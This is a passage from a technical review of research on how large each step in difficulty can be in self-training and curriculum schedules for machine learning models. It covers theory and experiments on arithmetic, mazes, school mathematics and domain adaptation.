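*Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides a better test of step length alone. It generated intermediate domains by blending internal features of source and target examples, which adds rounds but no new real images. On digits whose pixel values had shifted, adapting through four generated domains gave 79.1% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for a direct jump. On digits rotated by 45 degrees, the same approach lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 47.5%. The paper suggests that straight-line blends do not follow the path of a rotation. Four real intermediate domains, 9 degrees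 apart, raised accuracy on the rotated digits to 75.5%. Smaller steps can therefore help without new data, but only if the classifier can adapt from each set of intermediate examples to the next.

*Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns a continuous path between each pair of neighbouring domains. Adding domains helped at first, but then the gains levelled off. The method uses the correct source labels at every stage, which may limit the build-up of errors that gradual self-training allows.

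### More rounds with a fixed amount of training

In *Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild*, Abnar, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) varied the number of rounds while keeping the total amount of training fixed. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and made target sets by moving, rotating, scaling or blurring the images. In their plain version of self-training, each round uses only the target images that the model labels most confidently, which selects the easier images first without anyone marking how far each image has shifted.

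The rounds shared a total of either 1,000 or 500 training steps (updates of the model's weights, not increases in difficulty). More rounds improved accuracy up to a point, after which plain self-training got worse quickly. With 500 training steps, that point came after fewer rounds. On images moved sideways by varying amounts, accuracy was 67.6% with one round of 1,000 training steps, 80.8% with five rounds sharing 1,000, and 62.9% with two rounds sharing 500.

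Abnar and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline. Errors may accumulate over the rounds, or each round may get too little training for the model to adapt. The rounds share 1,000 training steps, so each gets 200 steps when there are five rounds but only 50 when there are 20. To separate the two explanations, they ran another test with 100 steps in every round. Accuracy on the moved images kept rising with more rounds, so insufficient training probably caused much of the earlier decline there. Accuracy on blurred images still fell, which fits accumulated errors better. Every blurred image had the same degree of blur, so the model had no easier ones to learn from first.

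Their alternative method, GIFT, also trains on blends of source and target features and gradually shifts the blend towards the target. Its accuracy levelled off instead of dropping when they added rounds within a fixed total. On blurred images it reached 54.5%, compared with 31.1% for plain self-training and 35.1% for the model before adaptation.

### From drifting images to harder problems

Kumar and colleagues allow the best boundary to change at every step, but they assume that a good linear classifier always exists and that class proportions stay the same. For their generated domains, He and colleagues assume that some set of features has the same relationship to the labels throughout. In both cases, the classifier needs to adjust something it can already do, such as recognizing a 7 after the image is rotated.

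A harder problem can look almost identical to an easier one and still require a skill the model hasn't learned. Suppose a model has learned to add two-digit numbers only from sums without carries, such as 23 + 45, and adds each column separately. If one digit changes to give 27 + 45, the model would answer 62 instead of 72. It would get every sum with a carry wrong in the same way, and retraining on those answers would reinforce the mistake. A distance that took carrying into account would show a large step, but the theory does not specify which features to measure, and finding them requires knowing what the model lacks.

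The analogy is stronger when harder problems use the same skill more times. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves a result for such tasks, in which the model starts from a known state, applies a sequence of operations and writes down each intermediate state. Difficulty is the length of the sequence.

How far the model can go beyond its training length depends on the operations. On a clock face, exactly one rotation takes the hand from 3 to 7. A model trained on short sequences of such operations can also solve much longer ones. With rearrangements of five objects, 24 operations move the object in the first place to the third. The model's attention then has more irrelevant matches to confuse with the right one, so the model can solve sequences only a constant factor longer than those it trained on.

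For this second kind of task, Huang and colleagues prove that self-training can double the length at each stage. A model trained on its own worked answers of length 2^*k* can solve problems of length 2^(*k* + 1) and then label those for the next stage. Going from length 2 to length 1,024 takes nine doublings, compared with 1,022 rounds if each added one operation. In their experiments, repeated doubling also extended the range of lengths the model could solve. A safe step here is a multiple of the current length, so it grows as training proceeds. The proof covers a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the network behind language models, on tasks that use the same set of operations at every length.

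## Theory and tests of step size when answers are checked

When answers are checked, the main risk of a large step in difficulty is a shortage of correct labels, whereas in gradual self-training wrong labels can build up. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, worked out how this shortage limits the step size. They compared an easy-to-hard schedule with a fixed mixture, which draws from all difficulty levels in every round. Their main result is about how many questions each round needs for the easy-to-hard schedule to have the better guarantee.

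### How accepted answers feed the next round

In each round, the model answers *n* new questions once each, and training makes the answers that the checker accepts as probable as possible.

With unlimited questions, this theory would predict a near-perfect model after one round, however weak the first model was. That doesn't happen in practice, so Liu and colleagues analyse what a limited number of questions can achieve. If the current pass rate is *x*, about *nx* answers survive the check. Leaving out a small correction for chance, the pass rate after training is at least

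F(*x*) = 1 − γ − *K*/√(*nx*)

Here γ is the share of questions on which the model does far worse than its average. *K* grows with the number of different models training could produce, the certainty the trainer wants, and the variation in pass rates among the remaining questions.

The formula contains a feedback loop, because a better model gets more answers accepted and so has more data to train on in the next round. Suppose γ is zero and *K*/√*n* is 0.2. A model that starts at 30% has a guaranteed pass rate of 63% after one round, 75% after two and 77% after three. The guarantee then levels off, because even a perfect model would have only *n* accepted answers to train on, which would leave some error. Four times as many questions would raise this ceiling to 89%.

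The loop also needs a starting pass rate of at least about 4.4% in this example. From 4%, the guaranteed pass rate falls to zero after one round. It also falls for very good models, from 90% to 79%, because a limited sample of a model's own answers may not be enough to preserve what the model can already do.

Experiments on single tasks of fixed difficulty roughly fit this pattern. On easy questions from DeepMind Mathematics, a collection of school-level problems, three rounds raised Llama-3.2-3B from 37.0% to 54.4%, while the much stronger Qwen3-32B fell from 97.9% to 96.7%. On GSM8K, where the models had to answer without showing any steps, Llama-3.2-1B went from 3.0% to 2.7%.

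The number of questions also mattered. Qwen3-8B started at 27.5% on GSM8K. Its score fell to 23.5% after three rounds of 600 questions each, but rose to 30.7% after three rounds of 2,400. The first round would have yielded about 165 accepted answers in the smaller run and 660 in the larger one.

A step up in difficulty can cause the same shortage. If harder questions cut the pass rate from 27.5% to 7%, 2,400 questions also yield only about 165 accepted answers. Four attempts at each question would bring the share of questions with at least one correct answer back to about 25%. A trainer can therefore partly make up for a larger step with more questions or more attempts. In the GSM8K experiment, allowing 16 attempts per question instead of one raised the final accuracy from 30.7% to 32.9%.

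### The difficulty ratio

Liu and colleagues measure a step by the difficulty ratio, which is the pass rate on one level divided by the pass rate on the next. If V*ᵢ* is the pass rate on level *i*, they assume that

((*i* + 1)/*i*)^β′ ≤ V*ᵢ*/V*ᵢ*₊₁ ≤ ((*i* + 1)/*i*)^β

The exponent β′ sets the smallest allowed ratio, and β sets the largest. A larger β′ means larger steps. The difference Δ = β − β′ measures how uncertain the ratios are.

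The table shows what happens when every ratio is at its minimum and the model solves 60% of level 1.

| β′ | Relative drop, level 1 to 2 | Relative drop, level 2 to 3 | Pass rates on levels 1, 2 and 3 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 13% | 8% | 60%, 52%, 48% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 18% | 60%, 42%, 35% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 60%, 30%, 20% |
| 2 | 75% | 56% | 60%, 15%, 7% |

When β′ is constant, the relative drop in pass rate from one level to the next shrinks as the level rises. At β′ = 0.5, the pass rate falls by 29% from level 1 to level 2 but only 5% from level 9 to level 10. The drop shrinks because of the formula that Liu and colleagues chose, so it is not evidence that later steps should be smaller.

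### Why moderate ratios need the fewest questions

Both schedules run for *L* rounds of *n* questions. The easy-to-hard schedule spends one round on each of *L* difficulty levels, while the fixed mixture draws equally from all *L* levels in every round. The final score is the average pass rate over all levels.

Moving up a level lowers the pass rate before training raises it again. Suppose a model has reached 70% on level 1, and take *K*/√*n* = 0.2 as before. With an exponent of 0.5, it starts level 2 at about 49% and is guaranteed to reach at least 72% after one round of training. With an exponent of 2, it starts at 17.5% and is guaranteed to reach at least 52%. With an exponent of 4, it starts at 4.4% and is not guaranteed to improve.

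Very small ratios have a different drawback. If the levels are almost equally hard, their order can make little difference, and guaranteeing a small advantage takes a lot of data.

Write *n*\* for the number of questions per round above which the proof gives easy-to-hard training the better guarantee. With Δ and the starting pass rate held fixed, Liu and colleagues show that

- *n*\* grows like 1/β′² as β′ approaches zero;
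- *n*\* grows at least as fast as 4^β′ when β′ is large, so it has no upper limit;
- one value of β′ in between needs the fewest questions, over any wide enough range of β′ and with enough data.

For large *n*, the proof uses an approximation that shows where this minimum lies:

*n*\* ∝ ((*a* × 2^((β′ + Δ)/2) − 1)/(*a* − 1))²

where *a* is the average of (*L*/*i*)^β′ over the levels. With three levels and Δ = 0.04, *n*\* is lowest at a β′ of about 0.37. The minimum is shallow. Anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5, the requirement is within 4% of its lowest value, and it is 12% higher at β′ = 1 and 64% higher at β′ = 2.

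The theory gives no single best step size, because the best ratio also depends on how predictable the levels are. Raising Δ from 0.04 to 0.2 moves the minimum to about β′ = 0.72. The theory does not predict an actual number of questions either, because the missing constant includes *K*, which nobody knows for a real model.

Larger ratios also narrow the range of starting models that the theorem covers. The proof requires the guarantee to rise in every round, which caps the first model's average pass rate. With three levels, Δ = 0.04, γ = 0 and unlimited questions, the cap is 75% at β′ = 0.2, 52% at 0.5 and 11% at 2. Models outside the range may still improve. Cutting the number of questions has a similar effect, and near a critical budget, the range of starting models for which easy-to-hard training has a proven advantage shrinks abruptly.

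### How far to trust the guarantee

The theorem compares the minimum pass rates that each schedule should reach, so the schedule with a lower bound of 50% could still end up ahead of one with a lower bound of 60%. Likewise, the proof requires "unboundedly many questions" at very large ratios, but real training might need far fewer.

A more serious problem is the assumption that the difficulty ratios stay within the same limits for every model that training might produce. Real ratios shrink as a model improves, since a model that solves everything has a pass rate of 100% on every level. With three levels and β′ = 0.5, the assumption caps the pass rate on level 3 at 58%, because the pass rate on level 1 cannot exceed 100%. Yet with unlimited questions, the formula for F guarantees a pass rate of 1 − γ on level 3. Both can be true only if γ is at least 42%, but Liu and colleagues describe γ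 as small.

When data are unlimited, the advantage of easy-to-hard training comes entirely from the same assumption, not from better learning. Easy-to-hard training reaches 1 − γ on the hardest level, which it trains on last, while training on the fixed mixture reaches 1 − γ on the full mixture. The proof then assumes that the easy-to-hard model has proportionally higher pass rates on the easier levels. For three levels and β′ = 0.5, this makes its average guarantee 32% higher than that of the fixed mixture.

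The argument against very large steps holds without this credit, because a low pass rate leaves few answers to train on. The exact value of the best β′ depends on the credit, so it deserves less weight.

Fixed ratios also rule out forgetting. The proof assumes that a model that has just trained on hard problems still does better on easy ones. This is not a safe assumption, because Kordi and colleagues found that training on one difficulty group could lower accuracy on distant groups.

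Finally, the theorem requires a checker that makes no mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones. About 3% of the accepted answers are wrong when the model gets 60% of problems right, but this rises to about 31% when it gets only 10% right. A checker that is good enough for small steps in difficulty can therefore leave a large share of wrong labels after a big step. Liu and colleagues leave this case to future work.

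### A test with controlled ratios

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on a task where they could set the ratio themselves. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a list of one-way links among 6 to 18 numbered points. The model had to find the length of the shortest route from one point to another, or answer −1 if there was none. Every correct answer was −1, 1, 2 or 3. They set the model's starting accuracy by briefly training it on separate examples.

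A solver program then picked a set of questions that could be divided into rounds in two ways. One schedule, the fixed mixture, kept difficulty the same in every round, while the other changed it by the chosen ratio from each round to the next. Both schedules used the same questions, so the comparison isolates the effect of grouping and order.

With 3,000 questions per round and Δ = 0.04, the advantage of easy-to-hard training generally rose and then fell as β′ increased. It was largest at β′ of about 0.2 to 0.5, where pass rates dropped by roughly 13% to 29% from level 1 to level 2. The pattern held across different starting accuracies. Each result was an average over five runs.

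Another set of runs fixed β′ at 0.25 and varied the number of questions. For most of the 15 starting accuracies tested between 35% and 55%, easy-to-hard training began to beat the fixed mixture at between 2,000 and 3,000 questions per round. With more questions, the advantage grew on average and varied less between starting accuracies. With fewer than 2,000 questions, the same β′ gave no reliable advantage, so a step size that works well with one question budget may work poorly with another.

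The levels in this experiment reflect how often the starting model succeeded, so a harder level need not require a new skill, as addition with carries does compared with addition without them. The model also gave only a final number, so every accepted answer was identical to the correct label. When a model writes worked solutions, it can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning, and training on that solution would reinforce the faulty steps.

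### Partial and full staging in school mathematics

DeepMind Mathematics sorts its problems into modules by type and provides easy, medium and hard versions. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one module at a time for three rounds of 1,000 questions. They varied the degree of staging from 0%, the fixed mixture, to 100%, with one round each for easy, medium and hard problems. At 80% staging, each round draws about 87% of its questions from its own level and 7% from each of the other two.

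More staging made the measured ratios between rounds larger. The table gives the final accuracy compared with the fixed mixture, in percentage points.

| Module | 40% staging | 60% staging | 80% staging | 100% staging |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| linear_2d | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| add_sub_multiple | 7.7 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 10.6 |
| div | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| mixed | 1.6 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| mul_div_multiple | 4.8 | 9.6 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
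| nearest_integer_root | 2.5 | −2.7 | −4.4 | −6.6 |
| div_remainder | 2.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| gcd | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| lcm | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| place_value | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −3.1 |

The largest gain was 17.1 points, on add_sub_multiple (adding and subtracting several numbers) at 80% staging. Full staging gained only 10.6 points on that task and lost 6.6 points on nearest_integer_root (finding a root rounded to a whole number). The exception to the general pattern was lcm (least common multiples), which did best at full staging.

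Nine of the ten modules did best at an intermediate setting, as the theory predicts, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because four of the six settings Liu and colleagues tested, which included 20% and the fixed mixture, were intermediate. If the best setting were random, about seven modules in ten would still do best at an intermediate one. Several of the differences are also small compared with their standard errors. For example, the best gain on place_value was 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.7.

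Two modules, add_sub_multiple and mul_div_multiple, account for most of the average benefit. Over all ten modules, the mean gain was 3.7 points at 80% staging and 2.1 at full staging. Without those two, the means fall to 0.9 and almost zero. The table also leaves out modules where the schedule changed the result by less than one point, so it overstates how often the schedule matters.

Partial staging shortens the step, but it also keeps some easy problems in the last round, while full staging ends with only hard ones. Because the test covers all three levels, the losses at full staging could come from forgetting easy problems rather than from the larger step. Separate scores for each level would help distinguish these explanations.

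*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* also favours a gradual transition. It reports that easy tasks are important at the start of reinforcement learning but should then be faded out. Liu and colleagues' partial staging, by contrast, still includes a small share of easy problems in the last round.

### Other theories and tests with checked answers

*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) analyses step size by the number of samples each stage needs. Splitting a task into stages helps if the stages together need fewer samples than learning the whole task directly. The paper's most favourable case assumes that each of *K* stages needs only the *K*-th root of the number of samples direct training needs. If direct training needs a million samples, three stages need 100 each, or 300 in total. Fourteen stages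 need about 38 in total, but 30 stages need about 48, so steps can be too small even under this generous assumption, because each extra stage eventually adds more samples than it saves.

A difficulty gap can also slow training when problems are not presented in order of difficulty. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning with checked answers on problems of different lengths. If each length is a moderate multiple of the one before, progress on shorter problems gives the model some success on the next length, and the two improve together. If the multiple is large, the model makes almost no progress for long periods. A model trained on a fixed mixture can therefore progress from easy to hard problems without a set order, if the mixture has no large gaps in difficulty. That may be one reason some trials have found no benefit from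 ordering the problems.

Choosing problems adaptively can reduce the amount of sampling needed to find correct answers. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026), the sampling required by an ordinary generate-and-check loop is proportional to *C*/ε, where *C* reflects how hard it is for the first model to produce a correct solution and ε is the target error. Choosing problems adaptively reduces this to *C* + 1/ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. With *C* = 1,000 and ε = 1%, the amount of sampling falls from 100,000 units to 1,100. The result does not specify how much harder each round should be, and it again requires a perfect checker.

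*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested easy-to-hard training on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. Training on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five gave an average accuracy of 44.8%, compared with 41.2% for random mixing and 31.0% before training. The same trend appeared when an oracle supplied a correct training signal, so fewer labelling errors in the early rounds can't fully explain the benefit.

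*A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026), the closest independent test of Liu and colleagues' prediction, used group relative policy optimization. Moving from medium problems to moderately harder ones improved performance, but moving on to a still harder group lowered it consistently across random seeds. The paper also notes that pass rates go out of date during training. A trainer who plans every step from the first model's pass rates may therefore take larger or smaller steps than intended.

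## Experiments on tasks whose difficulty is known exactly

Researchers can measure the difficulty of arithmetic, string and maze problems by a fixed property, such as the number of digits in a sum, whereas a problem's pass rate changes as the model learns. They can therefore set exactly how much difficulty rises at each step. They can also calculate the right answers, which the model never sees, and use them to track label accuracy from round to round.

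### An early run with written working

Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, taught a pretrained language model with 582 million parameters to add in two ways. The model can give the sum immediately (a fast answer), or it can work out the last digit and rewrite the rest as a sum one digit shorter, much as children do on paper (a slow answer).

The seed data covered sums of up to six digits. After training on them, the model could take the slow step on seven-digit sums almost perfectly, but its fast answers at that length were still poor. To label a seven-digit sum, it produced five candidate answers by taking one, two, three, four or five slow steps and then giving a fast answer to whatever remained. The most common candidate became the label. The model also labelled the same sum with its two numbers swapped, and Zhang and Parkes discarded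 the problem if the labels differed. They then trained the model to give the labels they kept as fast answers.

Each round added one digit. The model moved to the next length only after it solved at least 75% of 128 held-out fast problems and all of 128 held-out slow problems at the current length. If the held-out answers were the true sums, the schedule relied on correct answers even though the training labels did not.

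The model completed 28 digits, 22 rounds beyond its seed data, and failed at 29. A version with 300 million parameters started from eight digits and stopped after 24. A control run of the larger model started from five digits and reached only 21, so these end points are rough. Zhang and Parkes blamed accumulated mistakes and called the process "error avalanching", which gave rise to the later term "error avalanche".

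They also tested the final models' fast answers on sums longer than any the models had completed. The results show how quickly label accuracy would have fallen with larger steps if a single fast answer had been used as the label.

| Digits beyond the last completed length | 582 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 98% or more | 91% |
| 2 | 88% | 33% |
| 3 | 79% | 0% |
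| 4 | 52% | 0% |
| 5 | 26% | 0% |
| 6 | 2% | 0% |

A two-digit step would have given the larger model mostly correct labels and the smaller one mostly wrong labels. The range may have been wider with slow steps. In a separate test, a 582-million-parameter model trained on one to six digits performed the slow step perfectly on sums of up to nine digits. Adding one digit per round may therefore have been a smaller increase than necessary at the start, but Zhang and Parkes did not try larger ones.

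### Addition with direct answers

Lee and colleagues left out the written working for addition and trained a much smaller model, with 14 million parameters, from scratch. The table lists their standard schedules. In the mazes, a node is a point where paths can meet or end, and a hop is a move from one node to the next.

| Task | Seed data | Increase per round | Filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
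| Reverse addition | 1 to 16 digits | 1 digit | None | Near-perfect to 100 digits |
| Copying and reversing strings | 1 to 10 characters | 1 character | None | Near-perfect past 120 characters |
| Forward addition | 1 to 10 digits | 1 digit | Answer length | Above 98% to 70 digits |
| Multiplication | Up to 5-by-5 digits | 1 digit in one number | Answer length and vote of five models | Near-perfect to 9-by-9 digits |
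| Mazes with longer paths | 1 to 9 hops | 1 hop | Agreement of three models | Successful to 30 hops |
| Mazes with more nodes | 10 to 30 nodes | 3 nodes | Agreement of three models | Labels over 99.7% correct |

In reverse addition, both numbers and the answer start with the units digit. Going from 16 digits to 100 in one-digit steps takes 84 rounds. At 1,500 weight updates per round, that comes to 126,000 updates, compared with 10,000 for the initial training on correct labels. Such small steps would require much more compute with a large model.

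Forward addition uses the normal order of digits. The step was again one digit, but without a filter the model's accuracy began to fall after a few rounds and then collapsed. An extra digit is a harder step here than in reverse addition because the model must write the first digit before it has worked through the carries.

Lee and colleagues noticed that wrong answers to long problems were often too short because the model had left out digits. Their length filter compares each answer with the longest one in its batch and discards it if it is too much shorter. For forward addition, they set the threshold at two digits. The sum of two *n*-digit numbers has either *n* or *n* + 1 digits, so the filter can discard a correct answer only if the batch contains a wrong answer that is too long. It can't remove answers that have the right length but a wrong digit.

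This filter works best with small steps. If one round mixed addition problems with 11 to 15 digits, correct answers would have 11 to 16 digits, and a threshold of two would remove many correct answers to the shorter problems. A trainer taking larger steps would need to compare each answer only with answers to problems of the same length.

With the filter, accuracy stayed above 98% on sums of up to 70 digits after 60 rounds. If losses compounded from round to round, each round must have preserved about 99.97% of the previous round's accuracy. Preserving 99% would have left 55% accuracy after 60 rounds. Small increases in difficulty can therefore work over many rounds, but only if each round loses very little accuracy.

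In the reverse addition experiments, Lee and colleagues compared the accuracy of each round's labels with the retrained model's accuracy on sums one digit longer. The model was usually less accurate than the labels. When the labels were already poor, this loss carried over into the next round's labels, and errors compounded from round to round.

Using more problems did not make up for bad labels. In another test, ten models were first trained on correct sums of up to ten digits. Each then labelled between 10,000 and one million 11-digit sums. The total amount of training on 11-digit sums stayed the same, so models with fewer labels saw each one more often. Among models that started below 98% accuracy on 11-digit sums, more self-labelled problems led to worse results on both 11 and 12 digits. Stronger models showed no clear pattern. Liu and colleagues found that a trainer with a checker can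 partly make up for a larger step by using more questions, but without a checker, extra questions also bring in a wider variety of wrong answers.

### Multiplication: smaller steps were not enough

The multiplication experiment provides the main evidence on step size in this set, because Lee and colleagues first tried a larger step and had to abandon it. Their model wrote out a partial product for each digit of the second number, with running totals. Its seed data was five million correctly worked problems of up to 5-by-5 digits.

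Going straight to 6-by-6 problems led to poor performance, although the paper gives no figures for that attempt. A 6-by-6 problem has longer partial products than a 5-by-5 problem, and one more of them. Lee and colleagues therefore lengthened only one number at a time. Their first new problems were 6-by-1 and 1-by-6. The next round added 6-by-2 and 2-by-6, and so on until both numbers had six digits. They then repeated the schedule with seven-digit numbers.

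This replaced one large step with six smaller ones. Even so, without a filter, accuracy on 6-by-6 problems had reached only 13.7% by round seven.

Filtering made a much larger difference. On 5-by-6 problems, Lee and colleagues raised label accuracy from 31% to 93.3% by requiring at least four of five models to agree. By round seven, this voting had improved the results more than the length filter, and the two together gave near-perfect accuracy on 6-by-6 problems. By round 31, accuracy was near-perfect on problems up to 9-by-9.

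Strict voting may also make the real step in difficulty smaller than planned. If each model solved 31% of problems and their successes were independent, at least four would be right on only about 3.5% of problems. The actual share depends on how often the models succeed on the same problems.

The benefit did not come simply from generating more answers. Lee and colleagues also gave a single model five times as many self-labelled problems per round, without voting, and it did worse than a model given the original number.

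Writing out intermediate steps was also important. Models trained to give products without them did so poorly on longer problems that self-training was infeasible. The problems could not have been lengthened more gradually, because one digit is the smallest possible increase. In this situation, a trainer has to change how the model solves the problems before choosing a step size.

### Mazes: two ways to increase difficulty

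Each maze is a tree, a network with no loops, so only one route connects any two nodes without repeating a node. Lee and colleagues tested longer routes and larger mazes separately. The first increases were similar in relative terms, at 11% for route length (from 9 to 10 hops) and 10% for maze size (from 30 to 33 nodes).

Without a filter, label quality declined in both tests, and training collapsed when the routes were longer. Keeping only routes that all three models agreed on prevented this. In this case, the filter worked about as well as a program that checked whether each route was valid.

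The number of hops probably overstates how much harder the later mazes were, because longer routes gave the model fewer chances to take a wrong turn. Each maze in the test with longer routes had 30 nodes. A nine-hop route uses ten of them and leaves 20 that could lead the model the wrong way, while a 29-hop route uses all 30 and leaves no side branches.

The tests increased hops and nodes separately, so they do not show how large a step the model could take in both at once. Lee and colleagues expect that alternating between the two would work. The failed jump to 6-by-6 multiplication is a reason to avoid increasing both in the same round.

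### The safe range widens

After each round of training on copying and reverse addition, Lee and colleagues counted how many lengths beyond the training data the model could handle with over 99% accuracy. This count grew roughly linearly, even though each round added only one digit or character. A one-digit step therefore used up most of this range at the start but only a small part of it later.

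They then tried an accelerated schedule, drawing each round's new problems evenly from all the lengths where the model was over 99% accurate. The models reached the same lengths in fewer rounds and with less training.

How much faster problem length could increase depends on what widens the safe range. In the standard schedule, the number of rounds and the length of the problems increase together, so either could be widening it. If the safe range is a fixed share of the current length, length can grow exponentially. With a share of 10%, going from 16 to 100 digits would take about 20 rounds instead of 84. If each round instead widens the range by a fixed number of digits, length grows only with the square of the number of rounds.

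The first possibility resembles the doubling schedule of Huang, Wen and colleagues, whose proof covers tracking a sequence of operations. Lee and colleagues report exponential growth in some cases.

Multiplication also went faster with larger steps. Going from 5-by-5 to 10-by-10 by lengthening one number at a time takes 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 + 10 = 40 rounds, or 41 with the initial training, as Lee and colleagues report. Their accelerated schedule took 19 rounds and ended with perfect accuracy on 10-by-10 problems. It added about four new combinations of number lengths per round, compared with about two in the standard schedule. Since voting requires five models, running 22 fewer rounds avoids 110 training runs.

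For copying and addition, however, the accelerated schedule used test accuracy to choose the next lengths, which a trainer without correct answers could not do. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a practical version would need another way to estimate the safe range. Agreement among models is one option, but it would overestimate the range wherever the models share a mistake. For multiplication, Lee and colleagues show which combinations they added in each round but do not give a rule for new tasks.

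Because of the 99% requirement, the accelerated runs added only lengths the model could already label almost perfectly. They therefore support taking larger steps within that range, but they do not show how much accuracy a trainer could give up in exchange for fewer rounds.

Lee and colleagues added wrong labels at either round 5 or round 20 of reverse addition, then trained for five more rounds. Each time, the model tolerated errors up to a certain level before its accuracy crashed, and that level was higher at round 20. This is some indirect evidence that later steps in difficulty could be somewhat larger, even if they reduced label accuracy. The exact tolerance is hard to apply to real training, because in another test the model's own mistakes did more harm than random wrong numbers at a similar error rate.

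Lee and colleagues repeated reverse addition with pretrained Llama models of about one billion and three billion parameters. Progress accelerated faster in both than in the 14-million-parameter model, and the three-billion-parameter model extended its range furthest. The Llama models also needed less training data, about 77,000 examples per round, counting repeats, compared with about 1.5 million for the small model. Because the Llama models were both larger and already trained on text, this comparison cannot separate the effects of size and pretraining.

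### What happens when the step size varies

The experiments by Lee and colleagues do not isolate the effect of step size. Besides taking larger steps, the accelerated schedule used fewer rounds and less total training than the standard one, and it spread each round's new problems over more lengths. A cleaner test would compare several fixed step sizes with the same total training and number of self-labelled problems.

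Shin and colleagues used a larger step for addition problems, increasing the length by two digits per round for eight rounds. Their model was about the same size, but its seed data covered only three to seven digits. It improved little or not at all when trained on its own direct answers, although labels assembled from the answers to shorter sums did extend its range. The poor result with direct answers does not by itself show whether the step was too large or the starting model too weak.

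The clearest comparison of larger and smaller increases in difficulty uses correct labels. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), Huang, Nickell and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained language model with about 600 million parameters, to choose the next step of a proof without writing any working. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps ahead the model must search to tell the right choice from the wrong one. A problem with only one possible next step has a lookahead of 1, however long the full proof is.

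Each stage mixed problems evenly from lookahead 1 up to the current maximum. When accuracy over the latest 800 training examples reached 98%, the maximum rose by a fixed step, toward a target of 256. The table shows the highest maximum that each schedule completed. The schedules in the first four rows had the same computing budget.

| Step size | Highest lookahead completed | Outcome |
|---:|---:|---|
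| 1 | 145 | Still advancing |
| 4 | 212 | Still advancing |
| 8 | 256 | Reached the target |
| 16 | 256 | Reached the target |
| 32 | 192 | Stalled |
| 64 | 128 | Stalled |

Moderate steps did best. Larger steps failed because they made the new problems too hard to learn. All the labels were correct, so label errors cannot explain the failures. Training on the full range from the start, equivalent to a single step of 256, levelled off at about 45% accuracy. Each schedule ran with only one random seed, so small differences between them may not be reliable. The number of made-up words in the problems increased with lookahead, so larger steps also introduced new vocabulary faster.

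The number of updates needed with very small steps depended partly on the rules for moving up. Every stage required at least 200 weight updates, so a schedule with steps of 1 needed at least 25,600 updates to complete lookahead 128. A related run with steps of 8 completed lookahead 128 after a total of 27,575 updates. A lower minimum per stage might have made the smallest steps more competitive.

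The 98% rule would also be risky with self-generated labels. When the step is 1 and the maximum has reached 50, the newest level makes up at most 2% of the problems, so a model could fail every problem at that level and still move up. With correct labels, it can continue learning that level in later stages, but in self-training it would start labelling harder problems before it had learned the current ones. A trainer using such a schedule would need to test the newest level separately.

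The model also needed smaller steps as the problems became harder, whereas the safe range grew in copying and reverse addition. With steps of 64, the model could double its maximum lookahead from 64 to 128 but could not go from 128 to 192. With steps of 32, it reached 192 but could not complete 224, an increase of 17%. Steps of 16 still worked at that level.

One possible reason is that reverse addition repeats the same small operation for every digit, while a longer lookahead requires more search before the model writes anything. The model may therefore have been approaching the limit of what it could do without written working. When Huang, Nickell and colleagues fitted a curve to its progress with steps of 1, it levelled off at a lookahead of about 324. The same model trained from random weights had an estimated limit of about 120 and needed about 117 times as much computation to complete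 lookahead 35. Pretraining can therefore affect how far a schedule gets even when model size is fixed.

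## Building harder problems from parts the model can already solve

Shin and colleagues join smaller problems into a larger one, then combine the model's answers to the smaller problems to form the larger problem's label, instead of having the model label the larger problem directly. They call this compositional self-improvement. The label's accuracy depends on how well the model solves the smaller problems and on whether the rule for combining them is correct.

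### How to compose a label

In the addition task, Shin and colleagues join numbers end to end. Suppose the model correctly answers 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77. Joining the numbers gives the problem 1133 + 2244, and joining the answers gives the label 3377. The model then trains on the larger sum without seeing how it was split.

The rule breaks when a carry crosses from one block to the next. Joining 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105 gives 1160 + 2245 = 33105, but the correct sum is 3405. Both partial answers are right, so a more accurate model would produce the same wrong label. Shin and colleagues use only the model's partial answers to filter out any problem where a block other than the leftmost has a sum with too many digits.

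Zhang and Parkes also built labels for long sums from shorter ones, but their problems could take the form *a* + *b* + 1. The added 1 let a carry pass into the next, shorter sum, so they did not need to discard cases with a carry.

Shin and colleagues tested three other kinds of joining:

- In grid navigation, the model finds a route through a chain of rooms. The label joins its routes through the separate rooms and adds the moves through the corridors.
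- In the longest-run task, the model finds the longest run of one repeated digit in a string. The label for two joined strings is the longer of their two runs.
- In Bash, a language for giving a computer text commands, the model writes a pipeline, in which each command works on the previous one's output. The label joins the model's separate commands with the pipe symbol.

### Composed and direct labels on the same schedule

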